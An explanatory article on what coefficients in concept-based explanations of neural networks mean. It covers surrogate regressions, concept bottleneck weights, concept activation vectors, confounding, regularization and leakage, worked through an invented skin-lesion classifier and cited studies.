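# What the coefficients in concept-based explanations of neural networks mean

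## Concept explanations and the regressions behind them

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that people have names for, such as an irregular border on a mole, a bed in a photograph, or a polite tone in an email. The network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic, using millions of learned numbers, that nobody can simply read. Some explanation methods mark the pixels that mattered most, but this often doesn't help a doctor or an auditor much. Concept explanations usually give each concept a number instead, and the number usually comes from some kind of regression. Several quite different regressions are in use, but their results all go by names like "concept weight" or "concept importance".

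*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for partial presence, though other scales also work. A person can assign the number by looking at the input. When there are too many inputs to annotate by hand, a model estimates the number, and the estimate is called a *concept score*. One reason annotations and scores are not interchangeable is that a score can carry information beyond the named concept, a problem known as leakage.

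The *prediction* is whatever the network outputs for an input, right or wrong. For a classifier, it is convenient to use the *logit*, the output before the network turns it into a probability. A logit can be any number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), gives the probability. Logits of 0, 1, 3 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73%, 95% and 98%. Adding 1 to the logit therefore changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. This is why people mostly add up the contributions of concepts in logits.

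An example of such a sum comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Their network looks at a photograph and picks one of 365 kinds of scene, and they show an explanation of its answer "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 visual concepts. In one of their explanations of that class the largest coefficients belonged to bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind, so the equation has this form:

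score for "bedroom" ≈ b₀ + b₁·bed + b₂·cup + b₃·tapestry + b₄·lamp + b₅·blind + …

Each concept is 1 if the photograph contains it and 0 if not, and each b is a coefficient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual reading of the b's, which is that a linear coefficient measures how sensitive the output is to its feature. That is true when the equation produces the output. But the scene classifier never computed anything called "cup", and the researchers wrote the equation afterwards. We can't tell whether b₂ measures the classifier's sensitivity to cups without knowing how they got it.

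### Three numbers called concept weights

The bedroom equation is a *surrogate regression*. The analyst runs a trained network on an *audit dataset* (inputs with concept annotations, usually not the training data) and fits an equation to reproduce the network's predictions from the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, which handles categorical outcomes, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero to keep the explanation short. The coefficients, which the network does not use, describe how the concepts relate to its predictions in the audit dataset.

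A *concept bottleneck model* does use its weights to compute predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks with two parts. The first computes a score for every concept, and the second computes the prediction from those scores alone. For identifying birds, they used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second part was a single linear layer, so each species has one weight per concept and the weighted sum is its logit. *Concept frustration* (2026) uses the same design for a yes-or-no outcome, with a sigmoid after the sum. Some bottleneck models don't have such weights. For grading arthritis in knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues put a small three-layer network on top of ten clinical concepts, so no concept, such as "bone spurs", has a single weight.

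*Concept activation vectors* come from the reverse regression, in which the concept is the outcome and the network's activations (the intermediate numbers at some chosen layer) are the predictors. As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, the analyst records the activations for inputs with and without the concept, then fits a linear classifier that tells the two groups apart. The classifier has one coefficient for every activation, often hundreds of them, and together they form a direction in the space of activations. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) then gives each concept a single number, the share of a class's training images for which the class score would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance in that direction.

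| | Outcome of the regression | Predictors | Does the network compute its prediction with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate coefficient | the finished network's prediction | concepts | no |
| Last-layer weight of a bottleneck model | the true label, during training | concepts or concept scores | yes |
| Concept activation vector | the concept | the network's activations | no |

Real methods mix these. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular hybrid, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, as applied to a black-box network. The analyst trains a new bottleneck model to imitate the black box and presents the imitation's last-layer weights as the concept attributions. Those weights are exact for the imitation, but for the original network they are surrogate coefficients, only as good as the imitation. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods,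 sensibly requires the record to name the predictor under inspection, because the same displayed object plays a different role depending on where it came from. A reader who sees only a bar chart of concept weights can't tell which predictor was inspected.

### A classifier with a known formula

With a real network nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it helps to have an invented one where everybody does. Suppose a classifier looks at photographs of skin lesions and its logit for melanoma is exactly

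logit = 2B + R

where B stands for an irregular border and R for a ruler in the photograph. The ruler is not a fanciful choice. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, list rulers, along with surgical skin markings, band-aids and camera reflections, among the artefacts known to act as shortcuts in skin-cancer models. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the diagnosis in the training photographs without being part of the disease.

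Both B and R have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. At 0.5, irregular borders and rulers tend to turn up in the same photographs but often don't. The simplest dataset that fits this description has eight photographs, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no":

| Number of photographs | Irregular border | Ruler | Logit | Probability of melanoma |
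|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes (B = 1) | yes (R = 1) | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | yes (B = 1) | no (R = −1) | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | no (B = −1) | yes (R = 1) | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | no (B = −1) | no (R = −1) | −3 | 5% |

*Least squares* is the standard way to fit a linear equation to such a table. It picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared *residuals*, where a residual is the actual value minus the fitted one. With both B and R in the equation, the coefficients are 2 and 1, and every residual is zero. With R alone, the fitted value for each group of photographs is the group's average logit. The four photographs with a ruler average (3 + 3 + 3 − 1)/4 = 2, and the four without one average −2, so the fitted equation is 2R. Leaving out B has doubled the ruler's coefficient, even though the network hasn't changed.

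The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that a linear equation must be linear in its coefficients but not in its variables, so it may contain the product of B and R, or B squared. The book also lists good approximation of nonlinear processes among the reasons to study linear models, and a surrogate regression can at best approximate a real network.

### The diagnosis or the network's output

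The outcome in a regression on concepts can be either the true label, such as whether the patient had melanoma, or the network's prediction. The two are easy to confuse because they are columns in the same spreadsheet and a good classifier's predictions mostly match the labels.

Suppose that in the invented example, among lesions with equally irregular borders, those next to a ruler are malignant exactly as often as the rest. A regression of the diagnosis on B and R then gives the ruler a coefficient of zero, while a regression of the logit on B and R gives it 1. Both are correct, but an auditor who looks for a ruler shortcut by regressing the diagnosis will miss the one this network has. If a network ignores rulers but rulers do go with malignancy at the hospital, the auditor can make the opposite mistake and report a shortcut that the network doesn't have. Yeh and colleagues make a similar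 point about their measure of whether a set of concepts is enough to recover a model's predictions. They note that replacing the prediction with the label and removing the network's internal functions from the formula makes it a measure of the dataset, independent of the model.

The weights in a bottleneck model reflect both the training data and the model's own computation. Training sets them so that the output matches the true labels, so their values reflect what predicted the label in the training data. After training, the model uses them to turn concept scores into a prediction. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, but a bottleneck model can still use swelling to predict arthritis. Editing the swelling score would change the model's output, but making a patient's knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

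Taking the prediction as the outcome also changes what a residual is. In a study of patients, two people with identical measurements can fare differently, so part of every residual is chance variation. A classifier in ordinary use has no such variation, because it gives the same photograph the same logit every time. For the photograph with a ruler and a regular border, the equation 2R predicts a logit of 2 and the network computes −1, so the residual is −3. All of that residual is lack of fit, here because the equation has no term for the border.

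In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) split a residual into nonlinearity, the gap between the straight line and the true average at given values of the predictors, and noise, the scatter around that average. In a surrogate regression, two photographs with identical concept annotations can get different logits because they differ in something nobody annotated. This definition counts the difference in logits as noise, even though the pixels fully determine each logit.

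The uncertainty in a surrogate coefficient comes from the draw of inputs. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that is an exact function of a single predictor. They draw two datasets of five points each from a curve and fit a line to each. The two lines differ even though the data contain no noise. When the points come from a straight line instead, the two fits coincide. Statisticians often treat the predictors as fixed and only the outcome as random. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls this habit perilous when the equation is only an approximation, because then it matters where the predictors fall. The habit would make even less sense for a surrogate regression, because with the photographs fixed, nothing random remains and every coefficient would seem perfectly certain.

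### Arrows between concepts

A causal graph can represent the source of the 0.5 correlation between borders and rulers. Its points are variables, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly influences. In the invented classifier, the arrows from B and R to the logit are certain because the formula contains both variables. The formula doesn't determine how B and R are linked.

Dermatologists plausibly use a ruler more often when a border looks irregular, which adds an arrow from B to R. When we study the ruler, the border is then a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the concept under study and the prediction. Photographs with rulers get higher logits partly because the lesions in them are more irregular. With the same data and graph, the ruler is a *mediator* when we study the border. A mediator is a variable through which the concept influences the prediction, and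 here an irregular border leads to a ruler, which raises the logit.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create an association between them that exists nowhere else. If irregular borders and rulers were unrelated, but a hospital archived a photograph only if it showed at least one of them, archiving would be a collider. Looking only at archived photographs holds it fixed. Every archived photograph without a ruler would have an irregular border, so the two concepts would be negatively correlated in any audit dataset from that archive.

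You can't tell from a correlation matrix which of these accounts is true. To be sure of the causal graph, researchers have to build it themselves, as Rane and colleagues did with a simulator of toy brain images. Two of their variables influence both the image and the disease label, as a patient's sex or the hospital's scanner might. Only 15 of their 100 candidate concepts affect the network's internal activations, and the researchers measured the size of each effect by intervening on the graph.

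### Three questions for one coefficient

People who look at a concept's coefficient may want to know any of three things, all of which can be worked out in the invented example.

Photographs with a ruler have an average logit of 2, and photographs without one have an average of −2. R increases by two units from "no" to "yes", so the 4-logit difference is 2 logits per unit of R. This is the right number for predicting the network's output from the presence of a ruler alone. It includes the contribution of anything else that tends to appear with rulers.

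*What does the network respond to?* Among photographs with the same border, the network's output rises by 1 for each unit of the ruler concept, as in the formula. An auditor looking for shortcuts wants this number. We know the formula in this example, but for a real network we have to approximate it with a regression on whichever concepts have been annotated.

*What would change if the concept changed?* This question is about an intervention, and its average answer over many inputs is the causal concept effect. Erasing the ruler from a photograph and changing nothing else lowers R from 1 to −1 and the logit by 2, which again is 1 per unit. The effect of the border depends on whether the ruler can change too. If the ruler stays as it was, the logit rises by exactly 2 per unit of border irregularity. But if the ruler can change, and dermatologists do reach for rulers when they see irregular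 borders, a lesion that grew more irregular would sometimes bring a ruler into the picture, and the logit would rise by more than 2 per unit on average. "The effect of the border" could mean either, and the formula doesn't specify which.

Published concept weights are often poor estimates of how a classifier's output would change if a concept were removed. Tokas and colleagues blacked out the part of a face that showed a concept, recorded the change in a classifier's predicted probability, and compared the resulting ranking of concepts with the rankings from TCAV and from post-hoc bottleneck weights. On celebrity portraits, the rank correlations lay between 0.14 and 0.32 across three classifiers, where 1 would mean the same order. These results call for some caution because a face with a black patch is a strange input for any classifier, and the paper's own method, which agreed best with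 the blackout ranking, also works by hiding part of the image. Even so, correlations this low are hard to reconcile with reading the weights as the effects of removing a concept.

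## What a fitted coefficient describes

Surrogate coefficients are the coefficients of the linear equation that least squares fits to the network's logits. This equation is the *best linear approximation* to the network on the audit dataset. The definition is exact and doesn't involve effects. The approximation exists whatever the network computes, and Buja and colleagues define it without assuming that the true relation is linear. If the relation is linear, the coefficients are those of the true formula.

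A concept's *joint coefficient* is its coefficient in this equation when the other recorded concepts are there too. Its *single-concept slope* is what it gets when it is the only concept. In matrix notation, all the coefficients come from one formula:

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is a table with a row for each input, a column for each concept, and a column of ones for the intercept, and y is the column of logits. If every concept has mean 0, the formula depends only on how the concepts vary with each other and how each varies with the logit.

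In the invented skin-lesion classifier, the logit is exactly 2B + R, and B (irregular border) and R (ruler) have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The covariance of the logit with B is 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and its covariance with R is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The formula then amounts to two equations:

b_B + 0.5·b_R = 2.5

0.5·b_B + b_R = 2

The solution is b_B = 2 and b_R = 1. The numbers on the right, 2.5 and 2, are the single-concept slopes, because both variances are 1.

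Least squares always leaves residuals that have zero correlation with every concept in the equation, so an analyst who checks this correlation learns nothing about the fit. It is more useful to plot the residuals against each concept and look for a bend, as *Linear Model and Extensions* does with simulated data.

### The part of the ruler that the border doesn't predict

Solving the two equations together gives the ruler's joint coefficient but doesn't show what the regression compared. The *Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem* gives the same coefficient in two steps that are easier to interpret. The first step predicts the ruler from the border and keeps the residual. The second regresses the logit on that residual alone, and the slope is the coefficient.

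In the invented example, the best linear prediction of R from B is 0.5B, so the residual is R − 0.5B. Its variance is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Its covariance with the logit is 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.75. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, 0.75/0.75 = 1, which matches the formula.

The proof takes a few lines. Write the logit as b_B·B + b_R·R + e, where e is the least-squares residual, and call the leftover part of the ruler R̃ = R − 0.5B. Now take the covariance of R̃ with both sides:

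- The B term contributes nothing, because R̃ has no correlation with B.
- The e term contributes nothing either, because e has no correlation with B or R.
- The R term contributes b_R times the covariance of R̃ with R, which equals the variance of R̃.

So the covariance of R̃ with the logit is b_R times the variance of R̃, and dividing by that variance gives b_R. The same argument works with any number of other concepts, as long as the first step uses all of them to predict the ruler.

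The eight invented photographs show where the coefficient comes from. The last column gives each group's share of the sum of the squared R̃ values.

| Number of photographs | B | R | R̃ = R − 0.5B | Logit | Share of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 37.5% |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −3 | 12.5% |

The two photographs with an unexpected combination, one with an irregular border but no ruler and one with a ruler but no irregular border, supply three-quarters of the total, so the ruler's joint coefficient depends mostly on them. This is reasonable, since the other six provide little evidence about whether the network was responding to the border or to the ruler.

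An analyst must remove the border from the ruler concept, but removing it from the logit as well is optional, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. Suppose the analyst only subtracts from the logit everything the border predicts, 2.5B, and regresses the remainder, R − 0.5B, on the raw ruler concept. The ruler's coefficient is then 0.75, which is a quarter too small, because the subtraction attributed some of the ruler's contribution to the border.

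### What "holding the border fixed" means

The regression compares finished photographs with each other. It can't hold a concept constant, as an experimenter sometimes can. People still usually read a joint coefficient as the change in the logit per unit of the concept "with the other concepts held fixed". *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that the theorem is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking the phrase too seriously for the same reason.

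With the eight invented photographs, we can at least compare photographs that have the same border, with and without a ruler. But these are different photographs, probably of different patients, rather than one photograph before and after somebody removed the ruler.

With many concepts, hardly any pairs of inputs differ in only one. The bedroom explanation by Ramaswamy and colleagues used 37 concepts. If each is either present or absent, the 36 concepts other than the one being measured can combine in about 69 billion ways, and the larger of the study's two annotated datasets had 19,733 images. A regression on so many concepts mostly compares images that differ in several ways, and uses the linear equation to subtract the estimated effects of the other differences. This correction is inaccurate if the linear equation doesn't approximate the network well.

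Buja and colleagues call the usual wording "strangely abstract" because it refers to pairs of cases that agree on everything else and may not exist. They instead interpret the coefficient using actual pairs of inputs. For each pair, they adjust the output and the concept for the other concepts, then divide the difference in the adjusted output by the difference in the adjusted concept. The joint coefficient is the average of these ratios over all pairs, weighted by the squared difference in the adjusted concept. In the invented classifier every ratio is 1, so the weights make no difference. In a network that responds to rulers only on some kinds of lesion, the ratios vary, so the coefficient depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

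### The same network on another dataset

The invented classifier gets joint coefficients of 2 and 1 on any audit dataset where B and R both vary and aren't perfectly correlated, because the equation fits the classifier exactly. The coefficients fitted to a nonlinear network can change from one audit dataset to another.

A second invented network outputs 1 if a photograph shows both a bed and a lamp, and 0 otherwise. Beds and lamps occur independently in the photographs, so the joint coefficients equal the single-concept slopes. The average output is 0 for photographs without a bed, and for photographs with a bed it is the share that also have a lamp. The coefficient on "bed" is therefore the frequency of lamps, and the coefficient on "lamp" is likewise the frequency of beds.

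| | Each concept in 20% of photographs | Each concept in 80% of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on bed | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coefficient on lamp | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Intercept | −0.04 | −0.64 |
| Fitted output, both present | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Fitted output, one present | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fitted output, neither present | −0.04 | −0.64 |

An auditor with the first dataset would conclude that beds hardly matter to this network, and an auditor with the second that they matter a great deal, though both calculated correctly. If they added a column for the product of bed and lamp, both would get a coefficient of 1 on the product and 0 on the separate concepts. But they would first have to suspect that these two concepts interact, out of the 666 possible pairs among 37 concepts.

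Curvature, like interaction, can make a coefficient depend on how the predictors are distributed. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives an example in which the outcome is on average the square of a single predictor. The best line has slope 0 when the predictor is spread evenly from −1 to 1, slope 1 when it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and slope −1 when it is spread evenly from −1 to 0. Buja and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given average response at each value of the predictors, the coefficients depend on the predictors' distribution if and only if that response is nonlinear. They also point out that almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range. A surrogate can therefore fit very well on a set of similar photographs and badly on a varied one.

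*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines an equation as misspecified when its coefficients depend on the distribution of the predictors. An auditor could check for this by fitting the surrogate separately to, say, each hospital's photographs. If the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain, the equation is misspecified. The cause may be nonlinearity, or an unrecorded property that accompanies the concepts at one hospital but not another.

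Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 how much the choice of dataset can matter. They explained one scene classifier twice with the same method, first using the annotated images of the ADE20k dataset and then the 10,103 images of Pascal. For ten randomly chosen scenes, they listed up to five concepts with the largest coefficients in each explanation. For "hockey arena", the ADE20k list was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the Pascal list was plaything and road. For "bedroom", the two lists shared only "bed". Seven of the ten scenes had exactly one concept on both lists, and two had none. The other scene, "hardware store", had "box" on both lists, and also shelves if we ignore the difference between singular and plural.

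They found similar disagreement with methods that don't use surrogate coefficients. When they labelled 123 individual neurons by the concept that activates them most, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. They also compared the activation vectors learned from each dataset for 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, even though the vectors were fairly good at recognizing their concepts.

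Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the different make-up of the datasets is responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison doesn't rule out other causes. A concept that nobody annotated in one dataset can't get a coefficient there, and the penalty they used to shorten the explanations can result in an arbitrary choice among similar concepts. They also tested only one classifier with each method. Their results do establish that the top concepts can change almost completely while the network stays the same.

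They advise using an audit dataset that resembles the training data. For an auditor, it may be more important that the dataset resembles the inputs the network will receive in use, since the explanation is supposed to cover the predictions made on those inputs.

### Concepts that nearly coincide

Even with the right kind of inputs, the coefficients vary from one sample to the next, and correlation between concepts makes this worse. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the ruler's coefficient comes only from the part of the ruler that the border doesn't predict, and that part shrinks as the correlation grows. If r is the correlation, its variance is 1 − r². The textbook formula for the variance of the estimated coefficient is

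σ² / (n · Var(R)) × 1/(1 − r²)

where n is the number of inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. The last factor is the *variance inflation factor*. With more than two concepts, r² becomes the share of the ruler's variance that all the other concepts together predict.

The invented classifier has no noise, so the formula gives zero uncertainty at any correlation below 1. A real network also responds to things that nobody annotated. Suppose that some unrecorded property, unrelated to borders and rulers, adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the invented logit. The table shows the resulting standard errors with 400 photographs. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated coefficient and the one an unlimited dataset would give.

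| Correlation of B and R | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of the ruler's coefficient | Photographs where B and R disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.16 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the auditor would need about ten times as many photographs to get the precision that uncorrelated concepts allow. To separate the two concepts, the regression depends on photographs that show one without the other, and there are only ten of these (last column). Collecting more of them would help much more than enlarging the dataset at random.

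The uncertainty is about how to divide the effect between the two concepts. In the same 400 photographs, the standard error is 0.05 for the sum of the two coefficients and 0.32 for their difference. The auditor can therefore be confident that the network responds to the pair but unsure which of the two concepts it responds to.

The textbook formula also assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, but the gap between a curved function and a straight line usually varies in size. Buja and colleagues recommend standard errors that drop this assumption, such as those from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws inputs from the dataset with replacement and refits the equation, then measures how much the coefficients vary. They tested this on a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. By the usual formula, the coefficient on industrial land was 2.8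 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would count as clear evidence, but with the bootstrap it was 1.6. For median income, by contrast, the usual standard error was too large.

### What penalties do to similar concepts

Analysts often add a penalty for large coefficients to stabilize the estimates or shorten the list of concepts. *Ridge* regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, while the *lasso* penalizes the sum of their absolute values and can set coefficients to exactly zero.

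Two concepts can be so similar that the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, say 3. The ridge penalty is then proportional to 9 if the coefficients are 3 and 0, 5 if they are 2 and 1, and 4.5 if they are equal, so ridge regression tends towards equal coefficients. The lasso penalty is the same for all three splits, so small chance variations in the sample determine the split.

A numerical example raises the correlation in the invented classifier to 0.99 and adds a penalty to the average squared residual, equal to 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients' squares or of their absolute values. The first row of the table uses the exact logits. The second uses a hypothetical sample in which unrecorded variation has pushed the ordinary estimates to 3.2 and −0.2. This can easily happen in a small dataset because standard errors at this correlation are seven times those for uncorrelated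 concepts.

| Coefficients on border and ruler | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact logits | 2 and 1 | 1.47 and 1.38 | 1.97 and 0.97 |
| Unlucky sample | 3.2 and −0.2 | 1.58 and 1.27 | 2.95 and 0 |

Ridge gives similar coefficients in both rows, but they don't show that the network weights the border twice as heavily as the ruler. The lasso does well with the exact logits, but in the unlucky sample it drops the ruler, and a reader of the shortened explanation would conclude that the network ignores rulers.

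Goodness of fit barely distinguishes 3B from 2B + R. They differ by B − R, which has a variance of 0.02 at this correlation, while the logit has a variance of about 9. An explanation that uses 3B, and so leaves out the ruler, would still account for 99.8% of the variation in the logit.

Short explanations still have advantages. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find concepts in images, and they recognized 72% of the concepts present when given a list of 8, but only 57% when given a list of 32. Most participants also preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. But when the lasso has shortened the list, a concept's absence is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, especially if a closely related concept remains.

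### Units, logits and probabilities

A coefficient is an amount per unit, so its size depends on the unit. The invented example codes "no" as −1 and "yes" as 1. Coding them as 0 and 1 instead doubles both coefficients, and the same classifier becomes 4B + 2R − 3. If one concept is a length in millimetres and another is present or absent, their raw coefficients can't be meaningfully compared. Penalties have the same problem because they treat all coefficients alike, whatever their units. The convention is to rescale every concept to variance 1 before fitting.

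The result is a *standardized coefficient*, the change in the fitted logit per standard deviation of the concept. Standardizing makes concepts comparable, but it also makes each coefficient depend on how often the concept appears in the dataset. A concept present in a share p of the inputs has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a concept in half the images and 0.1 for one in 1% of them. If the concept in 1% of images adds 3 logits whenever it appears, its standardized coefficient is 0.3, while the concept in half the images gets 0.5 by adding only 1 logit. Given how often dogs appear in the two scene datasets, a network that responded identically to dogs in both would have a standardized coefficient on "dog" 4.6 times larger in Pascal than in ADE20k. Standardized coefficients can therefore vary between datasets even when the network is linear.

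The coefficients also depend on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities. In the eight invented photographs, a regression of the probability of melanoma on B and R gives 0.34 for the border and 0.11 for the ruler. The border's coefficient is about three times the ruler's, whereas in logits it is twice the ruler's. The probabilities fit a linear equation exactly here, but only because they are symmetric around 50%. If the network added 3 to every logit, a ruler would still raise the logit by 2 in every photograph. It would raise the probability by 38 percentage points next to a regular border (from 50% to 88%) but by less than 2 next to an irregular one (from 98.2% to 99.8%), so no single coefficient would describe both changes in probability.

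Some analysts regress the network's final decision on the concepts. The original invented classifier calls a lesion melanoma when the logit is above zero, which in all eight photographs happens exactly when the border is irregular. Regressing the decision on both concepts therefore gives the ruler a coefficient of zero. The ruler never changes the decision in this dataset, but it could do so for a lesion whose irregularity puts it near the threshold, and an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to know that.

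## Weights inside a concept bottleneck model

A surrogate coefficient can depend on the audit dataset because the analyst fits the equation from outside the network. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear last layer and a yes-or-no outcome, the network itself computes

logit = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b

where each s is a concept score and each w is a weight. If we raise one score by one unit and leave the others alone, the logit moves by exactly that score's weight. This is true for every input, however strongly the concepts are correlated, and there is no residual.

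The invented skin-lesion classifier becomes a bottleneck model if its first part computes a border score s_B and a ruler score s_R, and its last layer computes 2s_B + s_R. An auditor can read the ruler's weight of 1 from the last layer. If the correlation between the two concepts were 0.99, a lasso surrogate might drop the ruler, but the auditor could still read its weight in the model itself.

That is a strong result, but it is about the concept scores. We can learn about rulers from the weight on the ruler score only to the extent that the score matches whether a ruler is present.

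As with surrogate coefficients, the meaning of a weight depends on the unit of its input. In most of the sequential and joint bird models that Koh and colleagues built, the last layer receives each concept's logit, so a one-unit increase might raise the model's confidence that a wing is black from 50% to 73%. To switch a concept on or off, they set its logit to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in training. Suppose those percentiles are 6 and −6 for one concept with a weight of 1, and 1 and −1 for another with a weight of 3. Switching the first concept from off to on adds 12 to the species' logit, while switching the second adds 6 despite its larger weight.

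### How training shapes the scores

The meaning of a score depends partly on how the two parts of the model are trained. In an *independent* bottleneck, the first part learns to predict the annotations from the images, and the last layer learns to predict the label from the annotations themselves. The last layer's weights are therefore coefficients from a regression of the label on human-annotated concepts. This layer receives the first part's scores only when the model is in use, so its weights are not adjusted for errors in those scores.

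A *sequential* bottleneck trains the first part in the same way, then trains the last layer on the resulting scores. The last layer's weights describe how the label relates to those scores, including their errors. If the model detects rulers poorly, the weight on the ruler concept will usually differ from the one that true annotations would give.

A *joint* bottleneck trains both parts together, minimizing the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A very large λ gives the sequential model, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network whose concept scores needn't match the concepts they are named after. For values in between, training can change a score if that helps predict the label.

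On the bird photographs, the joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 17.5% for a standard network. Its concept errors were also slightly lower, at 3.1% instead of 3.4%. The improvement could come from better concept scores, from extra information in them, or from both, and we can't tell which from the error rates.

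On the knee x-rays, replacing the scores for just two concepts with true annotations reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Its last layer had evidently learned to use scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after.

They also tried replacing the small network on top of the x-ray concepts with a linear layer. Corrections then helped less, and they couldn't explain why. So the design with exact weights may not respond best to a doctor's corrections.

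### A border score that also encodes the clinic

Leakage can occur even when a score identifies its concept perfectly. Suppose the invented photographs come from a specialist clinic and a general practice, and melanoma is more common at the specialist clinic, even among lesions that match on border and ruler. Let K be 1 for the specialist clinic and −1 for the general practice. K is unrelated to B and R, and the true log-odds of melanoma are 2B + R + K. The recorded concepts don't include where a photograph was taken, but the network can detect it from the lighting.

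Joint training can then produce a border score of B + 0.5K. The last layer still computes 2s_B + s_R, which now equals 2B + R + K, so the model predicts melanoma as well as possible.

| Border | Clinic | Border score | Contribution to the logit | Contribution if the score is set to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| irregular | specialist | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| irregular | general | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| regular | specialist | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
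| regular | general | −1.5 | −3 | −2 |

The score is positive for every irregular border and negative for every regular one, so its concept accuracy is 100%. The displayed weights are still 2 for the border and 1 for the ruler. But moving a lesion from the general practice to the specialist clinic raises the logit by 2, as much as adding a ruler does.

Editing the score also changes the logit by the wrong amount. If a doctor changes the border from irregular to regular by setting the score to −1, the logit falls by 5 for a specialist photograph and by 3 for one from the general practice, but a real change of border at the same clinic would lower it by 4. Even confirming that the border is irregular, by setting the score to exactly 1, changes the logit because it erases the score's information about the clinic.

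Joint training can put this information into the score because doing so reduces the error on the label. In a sequential model, the first part isn't trained to reduce that error, but the last layer can still use any of the information that ends up in the scores by accident. The last layer of an independent model can't learn to use it, though the extra 0.5K would still move the logit when the model is in use.

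*Soft* scores make this possible because they can take any value in a range. *Hard* scores are only yes or no, so rounding the border score to 1 or −1 would remove the clinic from the example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test on datasets designed so that the concepts contain no information about the label. A model with soft scores still classified the inputs accurately, but with hard scores its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

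### Was there ever a bottleneck?

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In principle, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

To measure how much gets through, they withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list. They then estimated how much the scores reduced uncertainty about each withheld property, beyond what the true concepts already explained. The table gives the averages for properties relevant to the task. It also includes their remedy, a *minimal* bottleneck, which adds a penalty when a score can't be predicted from its own concept. Its figures are for the strongest penalty they tried.

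| Dataset | Leakage, standard network | Leakage, bottleneck | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, bottleneck | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
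| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The task in the first two rows was to name an object's shape, which the concepts predicted poorly. The ordinary bottleneck models still named nearly every shape correctly, so most of their accuracy must have come from something other than the concepts. All the models predicted the concepts themselves perfectly.

The scores even contained information about properties that were useless for the task. On Shapes3D, they reduced uncertainty about the object's orientation by 20.6%, although training did not reward this.

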